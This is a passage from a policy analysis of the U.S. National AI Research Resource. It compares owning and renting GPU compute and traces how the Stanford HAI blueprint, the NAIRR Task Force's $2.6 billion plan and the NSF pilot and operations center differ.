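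The advantage of owning looks larger for the newest chips. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of an eight-GPU B300 system at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $2.90 per GPU-hour under constant use. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the implied rental price of a B300 as $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026. Renting would therefore cost about 3.7 times as much as owning under constant use, and owning would be cheaper above roughly 27 percent utilisation. The listed ownership costs don't include staff, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower.

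That ratio depends on rental prices, which vary between sources and over time. The same report put the slightly older B200 at $9.52, whereas *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found on-demand rates of $3.70 to $5.90 for it in June and July. At those rates, renting a B300 would cost only 1.3 to 2 times as much as owning one. Part of the difference between the B200 prices may come from how each source measures them, but rents have also been rising. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius would raise its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October.

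An owner avoids rent increases for the life of the machine, but also misses any later fall in prices. Buying has become more expensive too. CASC (2026) describes a "rapid rise in hardware costs" that is making academic computing centres more expensive to run. If a government waits until rents are high enough to justify a purchase, hardware prices might also have risen.

### Can researchers keep it busy?

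A single laboratory would struggle to reach these break-even points. Sochat and Milroy, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that scientific runs are typically short and infrequent, and that a scientist might need a specialised cluster only a few times a month. Renting can be cheaper for such a user, even at a high hourly price.

A national facility can combine many such users. Ho and colleagues pointed out that scheduling software, which decides when each job runs, can even out demand. A business example in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* shows how much sharing can reduce costs. Dedicating four B200s to a coding workload cost $10,752, more than the $8,785 price of buying the same work from an AI company. When the users shared a larger cluster and paid only for a 160-hour monthly allocation, the cost fell to $2,560. Each chip cost $4 an hour in both cases.

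Renting can waste money too. In one performance study that Sochat and Milroy cite, researchers were charged $4,000 while waiting for the rest of a cluster that the provider never delivered. Simple comparisons of GPU prices also leave out the charge for moving data out of a cloud, which can add substantially to the bill.

Comparisons with cloud prices can easily mislead. *Value Delivered*, the University of Chicago's running estimate for its own cluster, puts the cloud cost avoided so far in 2026 at $2.7 million for 810,100 GPU-hours, or about $3.33 an hour, the average public price of renting similar chips. The university warns that this is not a saving, because the figure excludes the costs of staff, power and facilities, and because a large cloud customer would negotiate a discount. If each hour cost the university about $2.60, as the model in *Who Pays for Thinking?* implies at 70 percent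 utilisation, the saving would be nearer $600,000.

The NSF has been considering this choice for at least a decade. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended in *Future Directions for NSF Advanced Computing Infrastructure* (2016) that the agency keep monitoring whether commercial clouds were cost-effective. The NSF later asked them for a new study of its research computing, including options for integrating commercial clouds. The study committee presented its report, *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, on 12 November 2026.

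The report's summary does not rank owning above renting. It warns that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. It urges the NSF to form "whole-of-nation" partnerships with other agencies and vendors, and to focus on what researchers and students most need but cannot get from their own institutions. As the National Academies describe it, the NSF is short of money for computing whether it owns the machines or rents them.

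## What did the task force adopt, and what was built?

The task force agreed with the blueprint that academics needed both commercial clouds and public machines, but it did not adopt the plan to pay for commercial cloud credits first and public computing later. It proposed to fund both from the start and let providers compete for the money every two years, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The government has since built something much smaller. A pilot has combined donated commercial computing with public supercomputers since January 2024, and in September 2026 the NSF announced that two universities would run a permanent operations center.

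### What the task force recommended

The NAIRR Task Force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They included Li; Andrew Moore, who ran an AI division of Google's cloud business; and Dan Stanzione, who directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university centre that runs public supercomputers. The task force published an interim report in May 2022 and its final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), eight months later.

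| | Blueprint (October 2021) | Interim report (May 2022) | Final report (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of investment | Commercial credits first, with a public pilot alongside | Public and commercial systems together, in stages | Existing public and commercial systems first, new ones in later rounds |
| What settles the balance | Results of the credits and the pilot | Left open | Competitions among providers |
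| Main users | University PIs | Researchers and students at universities, nonprofits and federal agencies, plus small firms with federal grants | The same groups, plus educators and state, local and tribal agencies |
| Small allowances | Automatic for anyone eligible | Rapid review | Short form, with an answer from staff within two weeks |
| Operator | Federally funded research center, later a public-private partnership | Independent body under a board of governors | Independent body, with the NSF as home agency and a committee of agencies in charge |

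In its interim report, the task force divided the computing by type of job. Public machines could run single, very large jobs, and commercial clouds could run many smaller ones. Ho and colleagues had instead proposed starting with cloud credits and adding public computing later.

The NAIRR Task Force's final report proposed starting with existing systems and adding new ones later. The first round of money would expand existing computing centres, and the operator would negotiate discounted contracts with one or more cloud companies so that researchers could get recent chips quickly. The task force also wanted at least one supercomputer, new or existing, that could train a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Google had already trained a larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in 2021.

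The task force left the split between public and commercial computing to the funding competitions. Every two years, federal agencies would commit $750 million to at least six providers, each of which would serve researchers for up to six years and receive no more than $200 million. Reviewers would consider scientific and technical merit, cost-effectiveness, and how much a system would advance AI research and widen access to it.

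Ho and colleagues set no test of success for the blueprint's pilot. Repeated competition has the clear advantage of providing one, because a public machine would have to win its funding and a disappointing provider could lose its place. But the task force did not explain how reviewers should compare a six-year award for a machine with a cloud company's hourly price, which is the hard part of deciding whether to build or buy.

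The task force members went further than the blueprint in addressing lock-in. They asked the operator to specify a standard software environment, packaged to run at every provider, and their draft law required that environment to be open source. Maria Patterson had suggested much the same in her response to the 2021 request for comments.

Both groups wanted access to government data to depend on how sensitive the data were. The task force proposed an open zone and a secure zone, and expected to launch with only open data because the legal work on sensitive data would take longer.

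### Who would get in, and who would run it

Ho and colleagues had left businesses out, but the task force let in startups and small businesses that had won federal research grants. It also allowed other private-sector researchers limited use for work in the public interest. Academic researchers would still have priority when the operator allocated computing time.

HAI objected to this after the interim report. Ho, King and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence*, asked for a three-year pilot open only to researchers in higher education. They noted that agencies made 5,000 to 7,000 small-business research awards a year, and argued that the operator would struggle to decide which private research served the public. They suggested that other agencies could help such firms with subsidised loans instead.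 Small businesses remained eligible in the final report.

HAI appeared to have more success on small requests for computing. In its interim report, the task force had wanted every user to pass a review of a research proposal, with a faster process for small requests. Ho and colleagues replied that checking each request by hand would raise administrative costs, and that an early-stage project might give reviewers little to judge. Under the final plan, researchers still had to apply, but a request for about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a class for a semester, needed only a simple form. Larger requests would go to panels that met every quarter.

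The task force also departed from the blueprint in its choice of operator. A majority chose the NSF as the home agency because it already funded computing for researchers in every field. A steering committee of federal agencies would set strategy and choose providers, while a separate, non-government body would handle daily operations. The task force dropped the board of governors proposed in its interim report because two sets of overseers might give the operator conflicting orders. Under the blueprint's long-term partnership, technology companies would have helped govern the service. The task force mostly limited them to sitting on advisory boards and competing for contracts, although a company could still join a consortium bidding to be the operator.

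### Would $2.6 billion have been enough?

Of the total, $2.25 billion was for computing, data and other resources, $370 million for the operator and $30 million for outside evaluation. The total comes to about $440 million a year, less than half the lowest figure Li had once proposed.

The budget looks tight beside the NAIRR Task Force's own targets. At full strength, the service was to provide 140 to 180 million hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 560 to 720 million GPU-hours. If that is an annual figure, as the wording suggests, the sums are:

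- Annual spending on resources: $2.25 billion ÷ 6 = $375 million.
- Money available per GPU-hour: $375 million ÷ 720 million = $0.52, or $375 million ÷ 560 million = $0.67.
- GPU-hours that $375 million would have bought at Amazon: $375 million ÷ $1.19 = 315 million.

The blueprint's comparison implies the $1.19 price, which is for an older chip in constant use. At that price, the entire resources budget would have bought about half of the computing, with nothing left for data, software or training. The target was realistic only if public machines supplied most of the computing, cloud companies gave very large discounts, or prices fell. The members did not decide how to divide the computing between public machines and commercial cloud, though by their figures ownership was the better option.

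A second check gives a similar result. The members based their estimate on one agency's spending from 2016 to 2021, which implied a need for about $53 million per thousand users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, but the capacity target assumed 150,000 researchers and students with 1,000 hours each. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless newcomers need far less computing than established users or GPU prices fall, a possibility the estimate ignored.

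### Did the blueprint influence the plan?

In their July 2022 response, Ho and colleagues wrote that "a large majority of recommendations" in the interim report "aligned very closely" with the blueprint. Their examples were an independent operator, tiered access to government data, the use of existing federal data-sharing schemes, and computing reserved for research on trustworthy AI. The examples did not include the blueprint's central advice on computing, the dual investment strategy, which HAI was still asking the task force to adopt nine months after publishing it.

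This agreement does not show that one group persuaded the other. Congress had told the task force to cover governance, shared computing, government data, security and privacy, so any competent plan would have resembled the blueprint in its chapters. Both groups also borrowed from the same existing programmes. The final report's rules for computing requests closely match those of XSEDE, which the blueprint had used as an example.

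The documents contain little direct evidence that the blueprint influenced the NAIRR Task Force. The task force's interim report cites it once, in a note supporting the background statement that only the largest private firms can take part in some branches of AI. None of the final report's 55 notes cites the blueprint.

Ho, King, Wald and Wan also do not appear among the people who briefed the task force or the experts its members consulted, but several critics do. Kate Crawford of AI Now was one of the experts, and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke at a meeting in December 2021, two months after their institutes submitted their joint objection. Arvind Narayanan, who had asked for computing resources to check existing AI claims, spoke the following April.

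Citations and invitations are an imperfect measure of influence, however. The final report cites several works by Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, yet the members rejected AI Now's main request. HAI also had other ways to be heard. It answered both public requests for comments, as one of 84 respondents in 2021 and one of 24 in 2022, and Li took part in the deliberations as a member.

The task force mostly did not adopt the ideas that were distinctive to the blueprint. It left out the proposals to start with cloud credits, limit access to academics for a period, and give every principal investigator an automatic computing allowance. It did list a federally funded research center as one possible operator, but also listed a university, a contractor and a consortium.

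The most plausible exception is the Ethics Advisory Board, which would advise the operator on bias, fairness and risk and handle complaints. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), an interview published two weeks after the final report, Wald said that the board pleased him most and that the blueprint had proposed it. The task force could also have got the idea elsewhere. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist who did not co-write the blueprint, had briefed the members on how to review AI research responsibly, and civil liberties groups had sent comments.

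HAI had campaigned for the law that created the task force, so its influence on the task force's existence is easier to establish. It probably had a modest influence on the plan, and there is no sign that it influenced the choice between credits and public compute.

### What Wald thought was missing

Wald wanted "a bit more nuance" about the kinds of computing on offer. He accepted that the NAIRR might have to rely heavily on cloud companies at first. But he thought the plan should aim to shift work to federal supercomputers over time, because the blueprint had found that federal computing was about seven times cheaper under continuous use.

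He was right that the task force had set no such direction, and the budget figures above suggest that it needed one. But the sevenfold figure leaves out some running costs, which can be estimated from the NAIRR Task Force's final report. It advised that annual running costs, including staff, maintenance and power, should not exceed 20 percent of the purchase price. For Summit, which cost $155 million to build, that ceiling is $31 million a year. Using this in place of the $15 million maintenance contract raises the five-year cost from $192 million to $332 million. Amazon would then have cost about 4.3 times as much under constant use and 1.6 times as much under the blueprint's lighter schedule. Owning the machine would still have cost less, but by a smaller margin than Wald gave.

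Wald also misread the rule on companies when he said in that interview that small businesses with federal funding would get access "only at limited levels". The task force had applied that limit to other private-sector researchers and included these small businesses among the main users, so the final plan was further from HAI's position than he suggested.

King told Stanford HAI that the government needed to plan how to recruit and train people to run the service, especially at agencies that would supply data but had little technical experience. She also wanted to know how the NAIRR would protect people in government records and check that researchers' models did not expose them.

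### From plan to pilot

The task force attached a draft law to its report. The law would have authorised $440 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2028. In July 2023, lawmakers from both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR at the NSF. Congress had not passed it by January 2024, when the NSF began the pilot under an executive order. President Biden had signed the order in October 2023, giving the agency 90 days to start.

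The task force had suggested a pilot as a stopgap. Agencies would pay existing computing centres for extra use and invite researchers to apply, then wind the pilot down once the full service opened in its second year. The NSF's pilot lasted longer and became the main programme. It has supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of researchers and students, and has over 25 companies and nonprofit organisations as partners, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

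The plan's first stage alone was meant to have room for 50,000 researchers and students. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the pilot has reached less than a fifth of that number in more than two and a half years. The older public systems that the task force used for its cost estimate had supported about 2,300 projects over six years. The pilot's 800 projects are therefore substantial by the standards of academic computing, though few compared with what the task force members had in mind for a national service.

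The pilot includes both halves of the blueprint's advice in altered form. Companies donated the credits that Ho and colleagues had wanted the government to buy. Donations save public money, but they do not show what price the government could negotiate, and the donor decides how much to give and for how long. They also introduce academics to a company's tools without the competitive contracts that the blueprint relied on to limit lock-in.

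The public half began with existing supercomputers. This was faster than the blueprint's two-year construction project and let AI researchers try public machines, but it could not test whether a system the government designed for them from the start would be as convenient as a commercial cloud.

### A permanent operator

On 1 September 2026, the NSF announced an operations center for the NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California San Diego will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. According to Jamison, the operations center will oversee the organisations that supply computing and data, run the national portal that researchers use to reach them, train users and take over suitable functions from the pilot.

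These are largely the duties that the task force gave its independent operator, and the NSF is the home agency, as the task force recommended. The government has followed this part of the plan more closely than any other, though late. The task force wanted an operator under contract within a year of the programme's launch and a complete system by the fourth year. If work had begun when the task force published its plan, the fourth year would have been 2026, when the NSF was only announcing the operator.

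The choice also gives public institutions a central role in the NAIRR. Both centres run supercomputers, and the Texas centre's university leads the NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility. Their experience made them obvious candidates, but Stanzione of the Texas centre and Michael Norman, a San Diego professor, had sat on the task force and helped design the role their institutions now have.

The center does not add computing by itself, but it will coordinate with other NSF programmes, including one for regional AI infrastructure hubs. NSF committed $100 million to that programme in August 2026. Even if the hubs spent it all on computers, it would be about 4 percent of the $2.25 billion the task force wanted for resources, or roughly three months of its planned spending.

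The new center could still supply some of the evidence that the blueprint called for before the government chose between owning and renting. It will collect feedback from researchers who use both public and commercial systems. UC San Diego knows what it costs to run a supercomputer, and because it already helps run CloudBank, it also knows what academics spend on commercial clouds.
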